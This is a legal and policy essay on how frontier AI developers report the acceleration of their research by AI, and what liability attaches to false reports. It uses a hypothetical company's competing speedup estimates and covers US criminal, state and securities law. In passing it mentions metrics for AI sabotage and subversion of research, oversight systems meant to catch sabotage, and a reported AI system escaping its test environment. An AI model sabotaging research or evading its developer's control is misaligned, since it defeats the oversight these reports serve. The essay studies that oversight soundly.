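In a later quarter, Larkmoor's measurement team has good records but cannot agree on a best estimate. The trigger for an audit is still 2. The team has these facts:

- Researchers produce 6.25 times as much code as before they had agents, after the team discards padding and unused files. They used to spend half their time coding.
- When Larkmoor once doubled its research staff without adding computing power, its models improved about 40% faster.
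- The company's index of model capability rose 6 points this quarter. In the quarters before agents it rose 5 on average.

One member of the team wants to report researchers' productivity. Coding was half the work, so she applies the formula from Kwa's note by taking the square root of 6.25, which gives 2.5.

A colleague accepts the 2.5 figure but objects that models don't improve 2.5 times as fast when researchers work 2.5 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for the same chips. Doubling the staff sped up progress by a factor of about 1.4, which is close to the square root of 2, so he takes the square root of 2.5 and gets 1.6. But one episode of hiring may be a poor guide to the effect of agents. Using an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5 (the square root) would give 1.4, and 0.6 would give 1.7.

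The third member distrusts both formulas and uses only observed scores, dividing 6 by 5 to get 1.2. But she is comparing this quarter with the past, and a speedup is defined relative to the same quarter without AI. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress without agents might have dropped to 4 points, and the speedup would be 1.5. Her figure also lags, because the models Larkmoor scored this quarter came from research it did months earlier.

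All three could defend their work to an expert, and nobody has invented or hidden any data. Only the 2.5 triggers an audit. A statute that defined the speedup as the gain in overall progress would rule out the 2.5 but still let the company choose between 1.6 and 1.2. Whether an officer who signed the 1.2 would be making a false statement depends on how the law treats uncertain estimates.

### What the developers published in 2026

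Anthropic came closest to publishing a speedup figure. In August 2026, its public risk report described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

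Anthropic also set its own threshold at twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, but it left out the doubt. A regulator would have wanted to know about that doubt more than anything else, and a reader could not have inferred it from the published text.

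OpenAI published activity measures instead. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were also running a record number of experiments each, though OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had grown too. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers. Agents still needed help, with at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent-workday is worth less than a human one, so the 3.1 figure does not measure a speedup.

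By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

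Both DeepMind statements can be honest. The October statement describes a trend and the November one describes causes, and AI could be a major cause of progress that stays on trend if progress would otherwise have slowed. The statements were also made weeks apart and may cover different models. But if Google had to file a single number, the October method would support a speedup figure near 1, while Kavukcuoglu's account would suggest a higher one.

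### Figures an outsider could recompute

A regulator could avoid some of this by asking for facts instead of estimates. The table shows, for each of the 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues, whether an outsider with access to the company's records could reach the same answer as the company.

| Metric | Could an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research benchmarks | Yes, with access to the model |
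| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Only by running a new trial, which may come out differently |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight systems catch sabotage | Only from inside the company's systems |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Yes, with access to the model |
| 5. Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Partly; it may take new training runs |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | The tally, but not the truth of the answers |
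| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | The tally, but not the truth of the answers |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | Yes, if the company keeps software logs |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Partly, by re-examining a sample |
| 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Only the attempts the company detected |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Numbers yes, performance hardly |
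| 12. Division of computing power among activities | Yes, once someone fixes the categories |
| 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | Yes, from the accounts |
| 14. What AI systems may do without approval | The written rules, but not whether staff follow them |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments start with confidential reports on metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13. The last two are the most like ordinary bookkeeping, and they show how much AI a company uses. Most of the metrics that bear on the speed of research need a survey, an experiment or a new training run.

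Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, turned this distinction into a legislative proposal in August 2026. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers that have trained a model with 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training would file confidential quarterly reports on research automation. They would also have to report any material change within four business days. ARI modeled this schedule on the quarterly and event-driven reports that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

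The filings would centre on auditable measures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each of four categories of activity. Developers' own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours the AI's work is worth, would only supplement these measures. The regulator would write the measurement rules in advance. Companies would also report what share of AI output a human examined, keep their underlying records, and face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records. ARI would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalise a company just for making a truthful disclosure.

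However, the auditable measure may not change when research speeds up. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost all of its research but still depends on people for one step, such as choosing its direction. Automating that last step could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics. In OpenAI's figures, for example, high-level planning accounts for only a tiny fraction of what its agents write. If Larkmoor's agents took over the choice of experiments next quarter, their share of computing power might rise only from 30% to 31%. The four-day rule wouldn't necessarily help, because it depends on the company recognising a material change in automation.

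The measure can also change when nothing important has happened. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and the following week the computing power used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A regulator who watched only the category totals would have seen a large shift that had little to do with the pace of research. A researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite described the general problem by saying, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people.

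ARI's design partly addresses the objection by keeping the estimates in the filing. An examiner who saw Larkmoor's agent share triple while its reported speedup stayed at 1.2 would have good reason to ask how the company got that figure. Neither number would prove the other wrong, but the company would have to explain its method to someone who could check the inputs.

That only works if the examiner can see the logs. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities, a simpler accounting task than estimating a speedup. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports no finding of wrongdoing, and Anthropic was free to withdraw because the arrangement was voluntary.

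## Criminal and federal liability for false reports: section 1001, perjury and the FRONTIER Act

A federal agency is in a stronger position than METR was at Anthropic. A company can often decline to tell the agency anything, but lying to it is a crime even when no law required an answer. None of the three state AI laws makes a false report a crime, so whether a developer's executives risk prison depends on older criminal laws that were not written with AI in mind.

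### Section 1001

The main federal offence is in section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The statement need not be sworn or written. The section also covers false documents and schemes to conceal a material fact. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight in terrorism cases. The fine can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

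In one of Larkmoor's quarters, the chief executive read a memo that put the best estimate of the AI research speedup at 2.5, and filed 1.5 as the company's best estimate. Suppose that filing went to the Department of Commerce. A prosecutor would have to prove five things beyond reasonable doubt:

- The matter was federal. The department needs some authority over the subject, and a voluntary briefing would probably count. The chief executive need not have known that the matter was a federal one.
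- The statement was false. Larkmoor called 1.5 its best estimate, and it wasn't. If the company had only reported that a certain method gave 1.5, and the method did, the statement would be true.
- It was material. The Supreme Court's test is whether a statement has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision, or could influence it. The agency need not have relied on it.
- The chief executive knew that it was false, for which the memo would be the main evidence.
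- The chief executive acted willfully, which the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Knowing the section number is not necessary.

Materiality is easier to prove under section 1001 than it would be in a state case today, because prosecutors need to show only that the figure could have swayed a decision, such as whether to order an audit.

Omissions are harder to prosecute. Larkmoor's filing of 1.8 left out an unreleased model but contained no false sentence. Courts generally convict for concealment only if the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact, so the result would depend on whether the form asked about unreleased models.

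A company is criminally liable for crimes an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. Larkmoor could therefore be guilty because a manager falsified the figure, even if the chief executive knew nothing. But the fine is usually capped at $500,000, half of what California can already seek in a civil case. The larger threats are prison for the people involved and a ban on federal contracts, which agencies can impose for false statements.

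### What an oath adds

Perjury is a separate offence under section 1621 of title 18. A person commits it by willfully stating, under an oath that the law authorises, something material that he or she does not believe to be true. Section 1746 of title 28 lets a person sign and date a written declaration "under penalty of perjury" instead of swearing before a notary, and a material lie in that declaration is also perjury.

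The maximum sentence is again five years, so an oath does not increase it, and in some ways an oath makes a conviction harder to get. Under an old rule, one witness's testimony cannot prove perjury under section 1621 without supporting evidence. Most courts do not apply that rule to section 1001. The Supreme Court also held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury, so Larkmoor's chief executive could swear that the whole-project method gave 1.6 without committing perjury.

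The oath requires a named person to vouch for the report. Because the warning appears above the signature, that person cannot easily claim to have thought the lie was legal, which helps prove willfulness. An officer who has to swear to a figure also has a reason to ask where it came from.

### Lying to a state agency

Section 1001 can cover a report to a state agency if a federal agency oversees the state's programme. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction over false water-quality data sent to an Oklahoma agency, because the Environmental Protection Agency kept authority over the programme. No federal agency oversees the summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, so prosecutors would have to use state offences.

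New York's offence fits best. A person commits a misdemeanour by presenting a written instrument to a public office, knowing that it contains false information and believing that it will become part of the office's records. If the person also intends to defraud the state, the offence is a felony with a maximum sentence of four years. New York defines "written instrument" broadly enough to cover almost any document that conveys information, including a risk summary.

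California makes it a felony, with up to three years in prison, to knowingly offer a false instrument for filing in a public office. The word "instrument" describes a deed more naturally than a risk summary, so a developer would argue that the law doesn't cover the summary. California's perjury law carries up to four years in prison and covers written certifications, but SB 53 doesn't require a certification. Illinois also punishes perjury, but it seems to have no general offence of lying to a state agency without an oath. The same false summary could be a crime in New York, arguably one in California, and probably not one in Illinois.

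### SB 1047's perjury clause

In 2024 California nearly required AI executives to swear to their reports. An early draft of SB 1047, reproduced by the legislative database LegiPlex, required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certification of compliance, but did not mention perjury. By April 16, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required that certification under penalty of perjury. The officer would have had to describe the nature and magnitude of the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough. Developers claiming an exemption because they could reasonably exclude such capabilities would have had to swear to the basis for the claim before training began.

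Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, whether on a tax return or a driver's licence application, and that a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury (Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*).

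The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2. It granted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to swear to which risks a model "may reasonably cause" and how large those risks were. It argued that officers might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster, and that their lawyers would tell them to list everything. The firm cited research on company accounts which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions.

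Wiener was right about the law, but his opponents' concern about the paperwork was fair. It applies less to a speedup figure, which is based on records and describes a quarter that has already ended. But a nervous officer could still swear to a range from 1.1 to 3, which would be as useless to a regulator as a list of every conceivable risk.

Less than two weeks later, Wiener dropped the perjury penalty. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group that backed the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certifications became "statements of compliance", which went to the Attorney General and came under existing law on false documents. Fortune (2024) described the new penalty for lying to the government as civil rather than criminal. That may overstate the change, because filing a false instrument is a felony under existing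 California law.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) suggests that the amendment might not have made much difference. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and rarely win when they do, because intent is hard to prove. Brookings sees the penalty mainly as a way to stress the need for truthfulness. It also notes a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause to target a company.

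The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept the officer's signature and added a useful requirement that the signing officer describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing done and the outsiders relied on. If Larkmoor's chief executive had listed the memo, nobody would need to prove that he or she had read it. Leaving it off the list after reading it would be a lie about a plain fact.

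But the same bill weakened the fines. The main civil penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so it would not have covered a false statement of compliance that caused neither. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. A year later, SB 53 dropped the requirement for an officer's signature but allowed fines for false statements whether or not they caused harm.

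### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would move most of this reporting to the federal government. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Erin Houchin on an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. In September 2026, LegiScan listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral.

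The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has different rules on false statements for different documents. Confidential documents go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Document | Who must file it | What the bill forbids | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report | Every frontier developer | Knowingly inaccurate statements and false impressions | $1 million per violation per day |
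| Confidential summary of internal-use risk | Large developers | No specific ban on false statements | $1 million per violation per day, if a false summary breaks the filing duty |
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | No specific ban on false statements | The same |
| Post-assessment report, after an outside review | Very large developers | Material misrepresentations and omissions | $1 million per violation per day |
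| Registration | Large developers | False information | $10,000 per day |

Section 4(e), the clause on transparency reports, prohibits a company from knowingly conveying a false impression, so a misleading statement can be a violation even if every word is true. The clause has no materiality test, but it does have a good-faith exception. It covers only the subjects that a transparency report must contain, such as a model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments. Developers publish that report when they release a model, so a model that Larkmoor used only for its own research would never have one.

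A speedup figure is most likely to appear in the summary of internal-use risk under section 4(g), which developers would send at least every three months by default. The bill has no false-statement clause covering this summary. If Larkmoor put a false speedup figure of 1.5 in it, the government would have two options.

The general penalty in section 4(j) applies to any violation of section 4. The Attorney General could argue that a falsified summary isn't a summary of the company's assessment, so Larkmoor has failed to file. Larkmoor would answer that it did file a summary, even if a bad one, and that Congress banned false statements in another report but not in this one. Courts often treat such an omission as deliberate. California's "compliant document" rule is clearer on this point.

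The other option is section 1001. The summary would go to a federal department, and the Under Secretary would have to review it, which no official in California has to do. That review helps to show that a false figure could influence a decision. But only federal prosecutors can bring the charge, and they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the false statement was knowing and willful. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries and could sue for the civil penalty. A careless false summary might carry no civil or criminal penalty.

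If a court found that a false summary broke the law every day until Larkmoor corrected it, the daily penalties for 92 days would total up to $92 million, compared with $1 million in California for the same summary. But a court might decide that a company makes a false statement once, on the day it files. A failure to file is easier to treat as a continuing violation, so the government would have more to gain from arguing that Larkmoor never filed a genuine summary.

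The strictest rule covers post-assessment reports, which only very large developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) must submit. Section 5(p) bans omissions as well as misrepresentations in these reports, and it does not require knowledge. The reports mostly relay an outside assessor's findings, but the Under Secretary could require more information in them by regulation. A speedup figure in one of these reports would be subject to a much stricter rule than the same figure in a quarterly summary.

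The bill creates only one crime, the willful breach of an emergency order, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison. An executive who lied to prevent such an order would face at most five years under section 1001.

Section 9 of the bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reports on catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the target. Laws that do not single out AI developers, including New York's false-filing offence, would survive, but the state clauses on false statements, which cover careless falsehoods in confidential summaries, probably would not. The federal bill is weaker on careless falsehoods than the laws it would replace, although its maximum fines are far higher.

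Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill that would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company has promised to rewrite that wording, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A narrow blocking power makes honest reports more important, because the government would need good evidence from inside the company to show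 an imminent risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is already investigating AI developers without a new statute. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

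The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to show intent to deceive, which is the hardest part of a criminal case. The sanction is milder, though, because a first deception typically leads to an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order.

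Deception law also works better against overstatement than understatement. A customer might buy Larkmoor's agents because the company claimed a fourfold speedup. It is harder to argue that anyone bought them because the company claimed only a 1.5-fold speedup, unless Larkmoor used the low figure to present itself as safe. Customers never see confidential summaries, so a false one can't influence what they buy.

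An FTC inquiry can still help expose a false report. When the FTC uses its compulsory powers in a consumer protection case, a company must swear to its written answers, including any about its safety practices, even though no AI law requires an oath. If the commission asked Larkmoor for its internal estimates, the chief executive would have to hand over the memo, refuse openly and fight in court, or conceal it and risk prosecution for perjury or under section 1001.

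### Whether prosecutors could prove it

The usual objection to criminal penalties for false reports is that nobody can prove a willful lie about a technical estimate. Larkmoor's later quarter, in which three competent people reached estimates of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.2, shows the difficulty. If the company files 1.2 and describes the method, the defence can call an expert who sincerely prefers that estimate. A jury is unlikely to find beyond reasonable doubt that the figure was false, let alone that the officer knew it was.

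The objection is much weaker when the company states what it believes. "Our best estimate is 1.5" is a claim about Larkmoor's own view, so prosecutors could disprove it with a memo that puts the figure at 2.5, without anyone agreeing on the true speedup. The jury would only need to understand that the company had one figure and reported another. Criminal law can therefore be used against known lies, and sometimes omissions, but hardly ever against a slanted choice of method.

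A regulator could widen that reach by requiring companies to report every speedup estimate they produced during the quarter, with the method, the date and the names of the executives who received it. Larkmoor could still argue for 1.6, but it would also have to list the 2.5. Omitting the 2.5 would be a false answer about the company's files, which is much easier to prove than a false answer about the pace of research.

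Larkmoor could respond by writing down fewer estimates, or by having its lawyers commission them so that it could claim legal privilege. Requiring the company to calculate the figure by a set method each quarter would prevent most of this.

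## Certifying an uncertain estimate: the Omnicare ruling and good-faith exceptions

A criminal case generally requires a lie, but the state AI laws also punish careless falsehoods, so a developer could be fined for a figure it honestly believed. That makes it important to know when an estimate counts as false. An estimate of how much AI speeds up research can't be checked by counting again, as a warehouse inventory can.

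American courts have dealt with this problem most often in securities law, because companies that sell shares publish many opinions about things they can't be sure of. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

### What the Court decided in Omnicare

Omnicare was the largest American provider of pharmacy services to nursing-home residents. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document that securities law requires. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from manufacturers.

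Pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section lets buyers sue over an untrue statement of material fact, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, without proving intent to deceive. The funds expressly disclaimed any allegation of fraud. They argued that Omnicare had been breaking the law, so its statement was false whatever it had believed.

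The Court rejected that argument. An honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that it might not be, so the sentence is still true if the coffee turns out to be cold. But the Court described three ways an opinion can create liability.

An opinion statement can be false because the speaker does not hold the opinion. A chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture, while knowing that they come second, has misstated her own belief. The Court added that she would not be liable under section 11 if the televisions turned out to be the sharpest, because an accidentally correct opinion is unlikely to harm anyone. That limit would cause trouble in a speedup case, where a regulator wants to know what the developer itself thinks. A company that reported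 a speedup of 1.2 while believing it was 2.5 could argue that 1.2 might be right, and nobody could refute it. A law that asked for the company's best estimate would avoid the problem.

A statement of opinion can also include a false claim of fact. If the chief executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology", and there is no such technology, her sincerity doesn't protect her from liability. Likewise, a developer might write that it believes its speedup is 1.2 because its models' scores rose by 6 points. If they rose by 9, the stated reason is false, and anyone with the records can check it.

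The third way is to omit facts about the basis for the opinion. Readers of "we believe our conduct is lawful" will usually assume that the company asked a lawyer and did not ignore the answer. If it never asked, or its lawyers thought otherwise, the sentence can mislead them even if the belief is sincere. A company need not mention every doubt, however. In the Court's example, it can leave out one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues approved, even if the junior lawyer later proves correct.

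A precise opinion also implies more work. The Court compared a belief that a warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions with a belief that it holds enough to meet demand, and said a reader would expect a closer investigation behind the first. Similarly, a reader would expect a measurement behind a reported speedup of "1.2" but not behind a "modest" one. The Court also relied on an old common-law principle that when someone with special knowledge gives an opinion, they imply that they know facts to justify it. A developer reporting on its own unreleased models has a larger knowledge advantage than most speakers.

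Omnicare warned that companies would stop publishing opinions if courts could examine the basis for them. The Court replied that sellers have strong reasons to keep stating opinions, and that a company can protect itself by explaining its basis or making its uncertainty clear. A developer gains no customers from a confidential summary, so the first reply doesn't apply to AI reports, but a law can require the developer to report the figure. The second reply does apply well. A company that files 1.2 and explains that another method gave 2.5 faces little risk of liability under this test.

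Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but thought the omissions test was too broad. In his view, someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough, so a company that honestly considered its checks adequate would have misled nobody. But he accepted that readers may presume expertise on matters a company must disclose by law. A mandatory speedup figure would be such a matter, so this part of his objection is weaker for AI reports than it was for the opinion Omnicare volunteered.

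The decision interprets only section 11, and lawyers have debated whether its omissions test should apply to securities-fraud suits, which require proof of intent or recklessness (Bloomberg Law, *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem*). But the state AI laws forbid "false or misleading" statements without requiring proof of intent, so they are closer to section 11 than to fraud. A California judge with no precedent under SB 53 would probably start with *Omnicare*.

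### When the question itself is ambiguous

A developer might defend a low figure by arguing that it is correct under one possible reading of the form. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) makes that defence much harder. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Private plaintiffs sued SuperValu and Safeway under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. They alleged that the companies had offered customers discounts for years while reporting their higher retail prices to the government.

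An appeals court ruled for the companies. It reasoned that a company could not have acted "knowingly" if its conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of the phrase, even if the company had not believed that reading. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The question, as SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, is "whether the defendant knew the claim was false". Under the act, knowledge includes three states of mind:

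- The defendant actually knew that the claim was false.
- The defendant was aware of a substantial risk that it was false and deliberately avoided checking.
- The defendant was conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it was false and submitted it anyway, which is recklessness.

The defendant is judged by what it thought when it filed, so an interpretation its lawyers find later does not help it. The plaintiffs had evidence that the companies regarded the discounted prices as their usual ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

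A speedup report is not normally a claim for payment, so the False Claims Act would rarely apply to one. The Court's reasoning still matters because it is based partly on the common law of fraud. Suppose a form asks for the "speedup from AI", and Larkmoor understands from the regulator's guidance that this means a comparison with the same quarter without AI. Its lawyers notice that the words could also mean a comparison with earlier quarters, which gives a lower figure, and the company files that figure. Under the Court's approach, the lawyers' reading would not protect Larkmoor if it knew which comparison the regulator wanted.

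The Court gave less guidance on recklessness. Its decision did not explain how to establish that a defendant recklessly disregarded a risk, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger*. This omission would matter a lot for speedup figures, because every officer who signs one knows it could easily be wrong. Whether the risk was unjustifiable would probably depend on whether the officer disclosed it.

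### The safe harbor for forecasts

In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans. The safe harbor shields anyone who meets its conditions from liability for these statements. The U.S. Code contains one version for the Securities Act of 1933 and a parallel one, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, for the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

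The safe harbor has two main conditions, and a company needs to meet only one. Either the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about the important factors that could make the results differ, or the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Because the statute joins these conditions with "or", a company might escape liability for a forecast it knew to be false if its warnings were good enough. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* defends that reading, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has urged courts to consider what the company knew about past facts that bore on its forecast.

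Congress hoped that the protection would encourage companies to publish more forecasts. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC found that companies did not use it to disclose more or better information, and one explanation was that courts had given little guidance on the rule.

The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits under the securities laws. It is no defence against the SEC or a state attorney general, and it excludes statements in an initial public offering and in audited financial statements.

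A speedup figure for the last quarter would fall outside the safe harbor even if shareholders sued over it, because the figure, though an estimate, describes the past. Courts generally protect only the predictive part of a mixed sentence. If Larkmoor were a listed company and told shareholders that its speedup was 1.2 and would stay below 2 until next summer, the safe harbor could cover only the forecast. Even the forecast might not qualify, because the statute's definition mainly covers finances, plans and economic performance, and Larkmoor would have to present the forecast as part of one of those.

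A legislature might want forecasts in AI reports, since a regulator needs warning before research accelerates. It could reasonably copy the second route, so that developers are not punished for honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Copying the first would be a mistake, because a developer could then file a prediction it knew was too low, as long as it attached a page of warnings.

### The good-faith exceptions in the AI laws

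The state laws' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith came late in the drafting of SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among amendments that also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and withheld risk assessments of internal models from the public.

Three business groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still objected that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" would punish honest developers, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. They had a point, because the exception does not protect a developer that files a non-compliant document.

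The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, attaches almost the same good-faith exception to a clause that forbids only *knowing* falsehoods. A company can hardly be acting in good faith when it says something it knows is false, so the exception adds little, though it might protect a deliberate simplification such as a rounded figure. The bill also leaves "knowingly" undefined, so a court would have to decide whether the word includes deliberate ignorance and recklessness, as it does under the False Claims Act.

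| Rule | Must the government prove knowledge? | Good-faith exception? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: false or misleading statements | No | Yes |
| State laws: non-compliant documents | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: transparency reports | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: post-assessment reports | No | No |

Under the rule in the last row, a very large developer could owe a penalty for an honest mistake even if it had taken care, so it will fill its reports with qualifications.

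The California Legislature did not specify who must prove good faith. In the same act, though, it did assign a burden of proof for retaliation claims. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to retaliation, the developer must justify its action by clear and convincing evidence. Larkmoor could argue that the Legislature's silence on good faith therefore leaves the whole burden on the Attorney General. The better argument is probably that a party relying on an exception ordinarily has to prove that it applies, and that the developer holds the evidence about its own reasoning. The developer would then have to show good faith and reasonableness under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. In a FRONTIER Act case over a transparency report, the government would first have to prove knowledge, so the burden on the exception would seldom matter.

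No court has decided what "reasonable" requires. It can't require a correct estimate, since METR's evaluators could not determine the figure precisely even from inside Anthropic. It must require more than sincerity, because the statute requires good faith separately. That wording also largely settles Scalia's dispute for AI reports, since a company's own view that it had checked enough would not meet an objective standard. A court would probably ask whether the company examined the evidence it had, whether it chose its method for reasons other than the result it would give, and whether it included what a reader needed to interpret the figure.

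### Larkmoor files only the lowest estimate

Suppose a law requires a speedup figure and applies California's false-statement clause and exception to it. Larkmoor's team has estimated the speedup at 2.5 based on researchers' productivity, 1.6 after allowing for scarce chips, and 1.2 based on the change in its models' scores. Larkmoor reports only the 1.2, which keeps it below the audit trigger of 2.

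A court would probably treat the estimate of 1.2 as an opinion even without the words "we believe". In *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), a federal appeals court treated a bank's valuation of goodwill, an asset with no objective market price, as an opinion. The chief executive may well sincerely believe the estimate, since one competent member of the team prefers it and her argument may have seemed the most convincing.

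Larkmoor is at greater risk under the omissions test. An official who reads "1.2" will assume that it broadly fits the evidence the company has. But two of the three specialists reached higher figures, one of them high enough to trigger an audit. That is much stronger disagreement than in the Court's example of a doubt that need not be disclosed, where one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones.

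Larkmoor has a good defense if the law defines speedup as the gain in overall progress. The 2.5 figure then measures something else, and the company can leave it out. Only the 1.6 figure is a competing estimate, and a court could find its omission immaterial because neither 1.6 nor 1.2 would trigger an audit. If the law doesn't define speedup, the 2.5 figure is another estimate of the same thing, and Larkmoor probably loses.

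Suppose Larkmoor chose the model-score method in January, told the regulator, and applied it in April, all before knowing the result. That is strong evidence of good faith, because the team can't have chosen the method for its result. The evidence is weaker if the team had already tried all three methods on last year's data and knew which gave the lowest estimate. To find that out, the regulator would have to ask when the team first ran each method.

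It would look much worse if Larkmoor had planned to report the old method's estimate and switched methods after seeing that it was 2.5. There can be honest reasons to switch, such as discovering that agents had padded the code. A useful test is whether the team would have switched if the old method had given 1.1. Messages from that week might show this, but a court is unlikely to believe a reason that appears only in a memo lawyers wrote after the subpoena. The switch is also a fact about the inquiry, so leaving it out of the report can mislead the regulator even if the reason was good.

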